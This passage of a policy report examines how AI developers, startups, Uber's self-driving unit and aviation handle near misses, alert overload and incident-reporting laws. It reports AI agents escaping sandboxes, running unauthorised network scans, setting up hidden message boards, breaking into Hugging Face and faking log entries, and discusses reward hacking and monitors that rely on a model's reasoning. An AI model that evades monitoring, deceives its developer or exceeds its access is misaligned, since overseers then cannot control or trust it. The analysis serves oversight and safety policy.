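The near-miss effect could be stronger or weaker at an AI developer than in the experiments. Participants typically considered one or a few near misses, whereas a security team may see hundreds of alerts a week and become used to them. But team members also discuss alerts with each other, and one sceptical engineer might correct the rest. None of these studies tested people who monitor AI agents. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June to let a run continue could reflect the near-miss effect or an ordinary judgement that a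 network scan was part of the test.

Unlike airlines and hurricane forecasters, software teams can often rerun a near miss, as Anthropic did with the research model that had stopped its own attack. Ten reruns under the original conditions would show, with fairly little effort, whether a safeguard that held once tends to hold.

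## How do fast-growing teams decide what goes unwatched?

Even staff who take every near miss seriously have more warnings than time to examine them. In a young software company, many gaps in monitoring come from early decisions about which work could wait.

### What young companies put off

Software engineers describe postponed work as technical debt. A shortcut saves time today but can slow down later work until someone does the job properly. Each slowdown is "interest" on the debt, and doing the job properly repays the "principal."

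For *Software Development in Startup Companies* (2023), Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues interviewed CEOs and CTOs at 13 startups about the period from the first idea to the first public test version. The companies put speed first and postponed most documentation, formal planning and automated testing. They tested the product by hand and let users find the remaining faults. One interviewee estimated that a week of real use exposed 90% of the bugs. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), a guide for companies that build on machine learning, likewise advises that relying on customer complaints to flag problems may be reasonable.

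Putting off this work can be sensible because most startups fail, and careful engineering on a product nobody wants is wasted. Giardino and colleagues use the term "debt amnesty" for technical debt that disappears when a feature or product fails. Suppose a good logging system costs $100,000 to build now or $300,000 to add later, and the company has a 25% chance of surviving long enough to need it. The expected cost of waiting is $75,000, so the company should wait.

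The harm from an accident remains even if the company closes. If waiting to build the system also adds a 1% chance of a $20 million accident, the expected cost of waiting rises from $75,000 to $275,000, and the company should build it now. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm expects waiting to cost it $95,000, so it still waits.

The startups' engineers did set up a reasonable level of automated testing where a fault could lose data or severely damage the product or its users. This exception works only if engineers know in advance which parts of the product are dangerous, and its criteria don't include harm to people who don't use the product.

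In *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups*, Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2023) conclude that technical debt does the most harm when a company ships to many customers, expands its team or hands the product to another team. New staff don't know what a small team remembered but never wrote down. The researchers surveyed 86 startups and asked them to rate their problems from 1 to 4. Testing had the most debt, with a median of 3, while documentation, code and architecture (the overall design of the software) each had a median of 2. Debt in architecture was almost absent before a product's release and peaked while the company was trying to win customers. Teams of nine or more people reported more debt than smaller ones.

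Klotins and colleagues found that poorly written code had the strongest link with low productivity and quality, but they found no significant link for testing debt. Their survey relied on people's own ratings and underrepresented failed startups. Missing tests may have done little damage at these companies, or the damage may not have appeared yet. Either way, a missing test or monitor does not slow engineers down every day as messy code does, so they have less reason to fix it.

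Most of the surveyed companies had eight or fewer engineers, so the ratings are weak evidence about a large AI developer. The timing of the debt is more likely to apply, because a large company can also outgrow informal ways of working.

### Which events get a written review

When a service fails, many software companies write a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and what staff will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists five common triggers: downtime or degraded service that users notice, any loss of data, an on-call engineer stepping in, a slow resolution, and a failure of monitoring. The first two are harm already done, and the next two usually mean that something has already gone wrong.

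In the invented case of the agent looking for a sales file, the refused connection meets none of these criteria. If an on-call engineer stops the agent just before it reaches another firm's system, that probably counts as stepping in. If nobody stops it, the agent copies the other firm's data without deleting anything or interrupting a service, so the intrusion might qualify only as a monitoring failure, and only once someone discovers it.

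The same criteria would clearly have required OpenAI to review its outage on 4 July. It is less clear that they would have required a review of the network scan on 27 June, since responders investigated it but let the run continue. OpenAI's own rules may have differed, and a company's security team may use broader criteria than the engineers who keep its services running.

Google has good reason to be selective, because each review takes time. It also lets any stakeholder request a review, so an engineer worried about a refused connection can ask for one. But the engineer first has to see a harmless event as a warning, which people often fail to do.

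The criteria also affect what a company learns from its records. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 by what triggered the outage. New software releases account for 37% and configuration changes for 31%. Google uses these trends to choose which improvements to make. This is a sensible way to prevent outages, but an event that never qualified for a review cannot affect those choices, however dangerous it was. Google has since completely rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that contains this advice, so its current practice may differ.

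### The arithmetic of alerts

A developer can run an automated monitor on everything, but people still have to check what it flags. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, and ten of those contain a real precursor event. The monitor catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. On average, it produces 9.5 correct alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alerts are real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, every day.

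The table shows what happens if the developer changes one part of this system at a time.

| Change | Alerts reviewed per day | Share that are real | Hours of review | Real cases reviewed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 0.9% | 168 | 9.5 |
| Monitor catches every real case | 1,010 | 1.0% | 168 | 10 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 110 | 8.7% | 18 | 9.5 |
| Staff review a random tenth of alerts | 101 | 0.9% | 17 | about 1 |
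| A second automated check passes on 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 59 | 15% | 10 | 8.6 |

Perfect detection finds one extra case every two days and saves no time, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten saves 150 hours a day. The second automated check saves even more time, but it helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. This might happen if both monitors rely on a model's written reasoning.

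Whether reviewing a random tenth is good enough depends on whether the real cases share a cause. If they all come from one open network route, the sample has a 63% chance of including one on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. Staff can then close the route and prevent the rest. If every case has a different cause, staff will miss nine out of ten of the cases the monitor caught.

A developer also needs to know whether its monitor really catches 95% of cases. The monitor misses one case every two days, so reviewers sampling unflagged runs would have to read about two million of them to expect to find one. Planting known test cases and counting how many the monitor catches would take much less work.

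The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they see. Someone who reviews 48 alerts in a shift will see a real one about every other day, and could dismiss every alert unread and still be right 99% of the time. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop taking alerts seriously after seeing many false ones. If it leads reviewers to dismiss a fifth of the real cases, the developer finds 7.6 a day instead of 9.5 and records the other 1.9 as false alarms.

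If a team doubles its runs but not its reviewers, each alert gets five minutes instead of ten, or half the alerts get none. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of reviewing alerts as AI systems expand. Making the agents safer would not reduce this work much. If real cases fell from ten a day to one, staff would still have about 1,000 alerts to read, and only about one in 1,050 would be real.

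### Uber's self-driving unit

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by making a system slower to react. Uber's self-driving unit did this with its test cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second so that a false alarm could clear or the human operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it would not brake at full force just to soften the impact.

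On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the car hit. The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

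Uber's earlier collisions gave little warning of this one. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised it while it was stopped. The test car hit something in only two cases, once a bent post and once a parked car. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, and a manager who tracked the collision count would have learned mostly how other people drove.

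Operators of Uber's test cars told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company had trained them for it. Yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would do this. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so staff had many chances to notice the problem without anyone being hurt.

Uber could also have known more about its operators, because a camera in each car recorded them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and kept records only of the checks that found one, so nobody can tell whether they found 18 violations in 20 checks or in 2,000. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video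 of the operator in the Tempe crash before that day. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had recently received an award for her performance.

Meanwhile, Uber had been removing safeguards. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It justified the cut by pointing to a new tablet that made it easier for operators to record unusual events. Whenever its own software was driving, Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

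Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left a single, rarely checked operator as the last safeguard. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had the duties of a safety manager, so the person responsible for running the tests also had to judge whether they were safe. A separate safety manager might have asked which safeguards were left each time one was removed.

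Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had a separate safety department, two people in each car and a camera that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the braking delay and solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45. The changes suggest that Uber could overcome at least some of the obstacles to keeping the safeguards once it gave them priority.

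### Anthropic's freeze

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It had expanded its checks from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment, but a person still had to rule on each flagged environment. Staff could not filter or fix the reward hacks and configuration errors as fast as they appeared.

Anthropic staff also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Staff traced the accident to several configuration errors and found other problems that had come from "messy code accumulating over time" as the company grew.

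In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while each environment's creators tested and repaired it. Environments that needed fixing had to pass a new certification before returning to training. The freeze fits advice in *Scaling ML Products At Startups* to fix flawed data at the source before building ways for a model to handle it.

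A pause alone would not have been enough. Suppose staff create 100 environments a week and reviewers can vet 80. After ten weeks, 200 environments are either waiting for review or in use without it. Reviewers can clear these in two and a half weeks if nobody adds more, but if work then resumes at the old rates, the backlog will reach 200 again ten weeks later. Anthropic needed to review environments faster or create them more slowly, and it tried to speed up review by rebuilding the process.

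Some flawed environments stayed in training longer because reviewers dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic does not say whether these dismissals came before or after the freeze. Alert fatigue may have contributed, but the flaws were much more common than the precursor events in the million-run example, since Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments during the freeze. If 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will produce 140 alerts. About 68% of those alerts are real, so reviewers who dismissed them all would usually be wrong. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings and wants more precise monitors, so both the reviewers and the monitors may have been at fault.

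Anthropic does not explain what made the freeze possible, but its account suggests two reasons. Staff had concrete evidence of a problem, including the accidental training on chain of thought and signs of reward hacking, which had already led to three lost days of training in February. The freeze also applied to changes in the environments, and Anthropic does not report stopping training altogether, so it was probably much less disruptive than a full pause.

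Anthropic's security team had already begun a company-wide effort in early April, which could take priority over other work, including research. The company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, which made it harder for a manager with a deadline to end the effort early. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer. Few startups could spare that many engineers, though Uber's self-driving unit was large enough that it could have created a safety team before its crash.

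Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act. A model that learns to cheat in training may do worse work for customers, so much of the harm from a bad training environment falls on Anthropic. But an evaluation with an open internet connection mainly endangers outsiders. This difference may help explain why the spring effort overlooked evaluations, though a simpler explanation is that an outside firm controlled the environments in the July disclosures.

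## Which warnings must AI developers report by law?

A legal duty to report can make a company attend to events that a busy team would otherwise leave in its logs. California, New York and the European Union have each created such a duty for developers of the most powerful AI models, as has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the Californian, New York and European duties mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they don't require developers to report most precursor events to the authorities.

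### California and New York

State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It therefore covers models that the developer has not released. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
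- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The event must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

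Together, these thresholds produce odd results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if one person broke a finger as a result, but probably not if the model hacked a bank and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

New York's RAISE Act copies the four categories. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 breaches.

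The two states differ most on timing. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal decision. But in both states the reporting period starts only when the developer knows something about the incident, so it may never start for a developer that never reads its logs.

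Officials could also learn of precursor events from summaries of companies' risk assessments. Both states require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These developers must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. A company that promised in its framework to investigate every escape attempt would therefore have to do so. The threat of a fine makes such promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

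SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and pass what they disclose to officers and directors at least once a quarter. That might have helped the OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring, but a quarterly update could have arrived too late. The attack on Hugging Face came only about six and a half weeks after staff first saw the agents' message board.

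### Deception without harm

Only the fourth category requires no actual harm, so only it can cover a precursor event. In the invented case of the missing sales file, the agent's refused connection would not qualify, because the agent has not deceived anyone. If the agent then deleted the refusal from its log to avoid detection, it would have deceived its developer to subvert monitoring.

One of two further conditions is that the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because developers deliberately test for deception and would otherwise have to report the tests that elicited it. The condition does not exempt every evaluation. For example, a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

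The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for a material increase. If the deleted log entry raised a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that year from one in a million to one in 10,000, the estimated risk would be a hundred times greater but still small. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether that increase is material.

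The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduces such disputes with a numerical threshold and a detailed model of each plant. SB 53 leaves the first judgement to the developer, which may be the only party that has seen the evidence. If the developer decides that the risk did not rise enough to require a report, officials will probably never get a chance to disagree.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay", information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

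The Act's definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, covers events that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

It has no category for deception without harm. DLA Piper also notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

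The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds reporting deadlines for companies that sign it, which depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

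The Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the five-day deadline gives signatories a stronger reason to report a break-in than the Act alone would. But companies can choose other ways to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

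| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline in the Code |
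| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in July 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | In force, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August |

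The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers must report but face no fine if they don't. According to Latham & Watkins, the European maximum fine applies to companies that fail to report incidents involving high-risk systems. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

The difference in fines could change what a company does. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a report to cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The maximum fine in either state is smaller than that, so staying silent would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. The European maximum would be $600 million, so staying silent would be cheaper only if the chance of the maximum fine were below about 1 in 120. This calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation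 if people discover that it hid something, which may matter more than any of the fines.

### Which events each law catches

The table shows how the laws apply to four events, assuming that nobody is hurt and damage stays well below $1 billion. California and New York share a column because their categories are the same.

| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to escape its sandbox and fails | No, unless it also deceives the developer; then uncertain | No, because no listed harm follows |
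| Agents set up an unauthorised channel | Uncertain if they hide it to evade monitoring; otherwise no | Probably not |
| Agents overload an internal service and it goes down | No | Probably not, unless the service is critical infrastructure |
| Agents break into another company | Uncertain; California officials said no for Hugging Face | Uncertain; OpenAI reported Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about the Act's reach |

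None of the laws clearly requires developers to report the first three events, although all three occurred at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. On the unauthorised channel, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) similarly places a wiki that OpenAI's agents used below the European threshold. Hennis writes for a company that sells compliance training, so his view carries less weight than a regulator's would.

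### How the rules met the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office did not specify in either statement which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

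The three categories that depend on harm clearly did not apply. Nobody was hurt, and even the $100 million worth of computing that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for was a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. The deception category is harder to rule out, because the attacking agents had faked some log entries during a test of hacking, not deception. But the fake entries METR found were minor, so an official could reasonably conclude that they did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR reported them 16 days after Snow spoke, so his answer may not have taken them into account.

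Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

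OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that it may not have been required to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A later case could escape the reporting duty because of how the Act treats unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Ying, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duty to report depends on that definition. On this reading, a developer might have to file a report if a released model broke into another company, but not if an unreleased one did the same during a test. The exclusion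 could cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

California's law covers models from the start of training, but it usually requires developers to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or enormous damage. The European law has a lower threshold for harm, but the duty to report may start later in a model's life. A break-in by an unreleased model that does a few million dollars of damage could therefore fall outside both laws. Developers are also most likely to switch safeguards off when they test unreleased models.

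OpenAI seems to have interpreted the European duty narrowly. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not formally reported its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers had revealed the activity and alleged that the agents looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. It also had not reported that its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an event must be to require a report, so these omissions do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

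The AI Office can also question companies without waiting for a report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If it does not, the office may struggle to compel full answers about the tests where the problems began.

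The deadlines mattered little in this case because OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, the day after it worked out its role. If every law had applied, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the five-day European rule and 4 August in California.

For a precursor event, the deadline could matter much more. If the network scan that responders traced on 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. Someone at OpenAI would have had to describe in writing what the agents were doing and why the run was continuing, although a report alone would not have stopped them.

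### What US federal law requires

US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. According to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the event also triggers another rule.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that deceives consumers about the safety of its products, for example by concealing known weaknesses.

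These rules protect investors and consumers, so their thresholds have little to do with how close an event came to a serious accident. A company may have to send thousands of letters after a leak of customer records, even if the leak reveals nothing new about a model, but it may not have to send any when an agent gets past all but one safeguard. For a very large company, even a breach that costs tens of millions of dollars may not be material to investors.

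That leaves much of the decision to the developers. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, although governments were demanding change. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and AI developers' own disclosures.

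### Do thresholds shape what companies record?

A high threshold gives developers little legal reason to keep track of smaller events. It may even discourage them from doing so, since a detailed log can trigger a reporting deadline. Definitions can affect what people write down: the chemical workers did not report events outside their programme's definition of a near miss, although that definition was set by a company rather than by law.

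The evidence about AI developers is less direct. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU but not the two milder cases, as one would expect if the threshold affected its decisions. But it may still have kept thorough records of all three. OpenAI could not confirm the RubyGems allegation, which could mean that its records were incomplete or that the allegation was wrong.

However, public attention can evidently make a company look for incidents well below the legal reporting threshold, at least for a few months after a scandal. Anthropic searched its old evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure, though no reporting law required it to. According to Euractiv, OpenAI published further cases of misbehaviour in September and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

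A duty to report serious incidents can also encourage companies to record smaller ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Code requires reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A developer can't provide either if it deleted the logs from the weeks before the incident. But it could meet this requirement by storing its logs and reading them only after something goes wrong, which would help investigators without preventing the accident.

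From January 2027, California must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires New York's first report a year later. If California's first report contains no incidents, it will be unclear whether the models behaved well, or whether developers missed incidents or judged them to be below the threshold.

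A better test would compare what developers log before and after a reporting threshold changes. New York may provide one, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements. If the office required reports of failed escape attempts, for example, and developers then began logging refused connections they used to discard, that would be direct evidence that the threshold had affected what they log.

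## How did aviation and the chemical industry come to track precursors?

American aviation and chemical companies collect and investigate many events in which nobody was hurt, the kind that AI reporting laws mostly leave out. Aviation began doing so nationally after an airliner hit a mountain in 1974. Chemical plants have been legally required to investigate such events since 1992, but the oil and chemical industries didn't agree on a common way to count them until after an explosion in 2005.

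### The warning that TWA never received

TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles Airport on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe.

United's pilots already knew of the danger from a United crew's near miss six weeks earlier. NASA later recounted that the airline had just started an internal programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously.

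Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the confusing wording, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, the system lacked someone whose job was to pass warnings on, as well as a channel for reporting them.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

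The FAA both writes the rules of American aviation and punishes people who break them, which made it poorly suited to collect reports from people about their own mistakes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a scheme the FAA ran from 1968 to 1971 for reporting near misses between aircraft. After about a year the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they had provided.

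The FAA tried again in 1975, after the TWA crash, and according to AOPA received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the agency that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. So the FAA agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, because NASA had no power to punish pilots and had researchers who studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

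| Period | Who received reports | Protection for reporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 | FAA | Immunity, withdrawn after about a year | Reports collapsed |
| 1975–76 | FAA | Waiver of discipline | No reports in the first six months |
| 1976–79 | NASA | Anonymity, and immunity for everyone involved in the event | About 400 reports a month at first |
| Since 1979 | NASA | Anonymity, and limited relief for the reporter only | Growth to more than 10,000 reports a month |

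The first scheme is good evidence that immunity mattered, because the protection changed while the recipient stayed the same. The second suggests that a waiver was not enough when reports went to the agency that enforced the rules. The third scheme had early success after the move to NASA, but the move also brought stronger anonymity and the support of the main aviation organisations, so it is unclear how much of that success came from the change of recipient alone.

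In 1979 FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to end the immunity altogether. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Supporters replied that only about 3% of reports concerned FAA enforcement matters. Congressman John Burton found that over a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time.

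Both sides had a point. Immunity did let some people escape punishment, and under the original rules one person's report protected everyone involved. The compromise kept reports anonymous but limited immunity to the person who filed. Reporting continued to grow, so the system evidently didn't need such broad immunity. But air traffic also grew and filing became easier, so we can't tell from the growth how many people stopped reporting because of the change.

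### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can report an unsafe event or condition, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they can call the reporter to clear up details.

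The top of each form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt, keeping no copy. Staff then remove anything else that might identify the people involved. In the public database, for example, an airport's name may become "ZZZ". Finally, staff destroy the original report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

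The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, without removing the names. This exclusion makes the bargain easier to defend in public, because nobody can use a report to escape responsibility for a crash.

For everything else, the reporter gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report as evidence in an enforcement action. The FAA can still learn about a violation from radar or a witness, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

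- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

This safe harbour is narrower than many pilots may assume. The FAA can still record the violation, and the pilot would then have no protection from a penalty for another violation in the next five years. "Inadvertent" is also a stricter test than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either.

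By April 2026 the system was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and had collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, about 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Airlines can also forward copies of reports their employees file internally, so the total depends partly on whether airlines do this.

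Few of these reports get a full analysis. AOPA reported around 2018 that about 7% reached the online database and that funding had been flat since 1997. In February 2026, NASA issued 36 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports it received. Two experts first read every report, so this filtering is less dangerous than it would be if 93% of reports went unread.

### From a report to a repair

An early success involved an incident that closely resembled the TWA accident. According to Eisenbraun, a pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night received permission to descend to 3,500 feet and then directions from a controller. The pilot grew worried about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from another pilot, so it had evidence that neither pilot could have assembled alone. NASA told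 the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

However, NASA can only ask others to fix problems. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes reports from skilled pilots who had almost lost control in the turbulence behind a Boeing 757 while following at the prescribed distance. The analysts recognised the danger, but the information did not reach the right FAA officials. The agency took no corrective action until such turbulence had caused several accidents.

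Giving NASA the power to order repairs might have prevented some of those accidents, but it could also have compromised the system's neutrality. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that NASA does not monitor or demand corrective action, because people may stop reporting if they think it is taking sides. The system therefore depends on the regulator to heed the reports.

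American Airlines tried a different design in the 1990s. Its pilots reported to a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and the FAA responded to unintentional violations with a reprimand instead of a harsher penalty. Because the committee knew which airline was involved, it could change confusing procedures and arrange training itself. Tamuz points out that NASA prevents such fixes by removing airline names from reports, but that NASA's national database can reveal a pattern in events that a single airline would dismiss as isolated. Other airlines later adopted versions of the committee, so a pilot today may be able to report to both a committee and NASA.

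### Recording precursors without asking anyone

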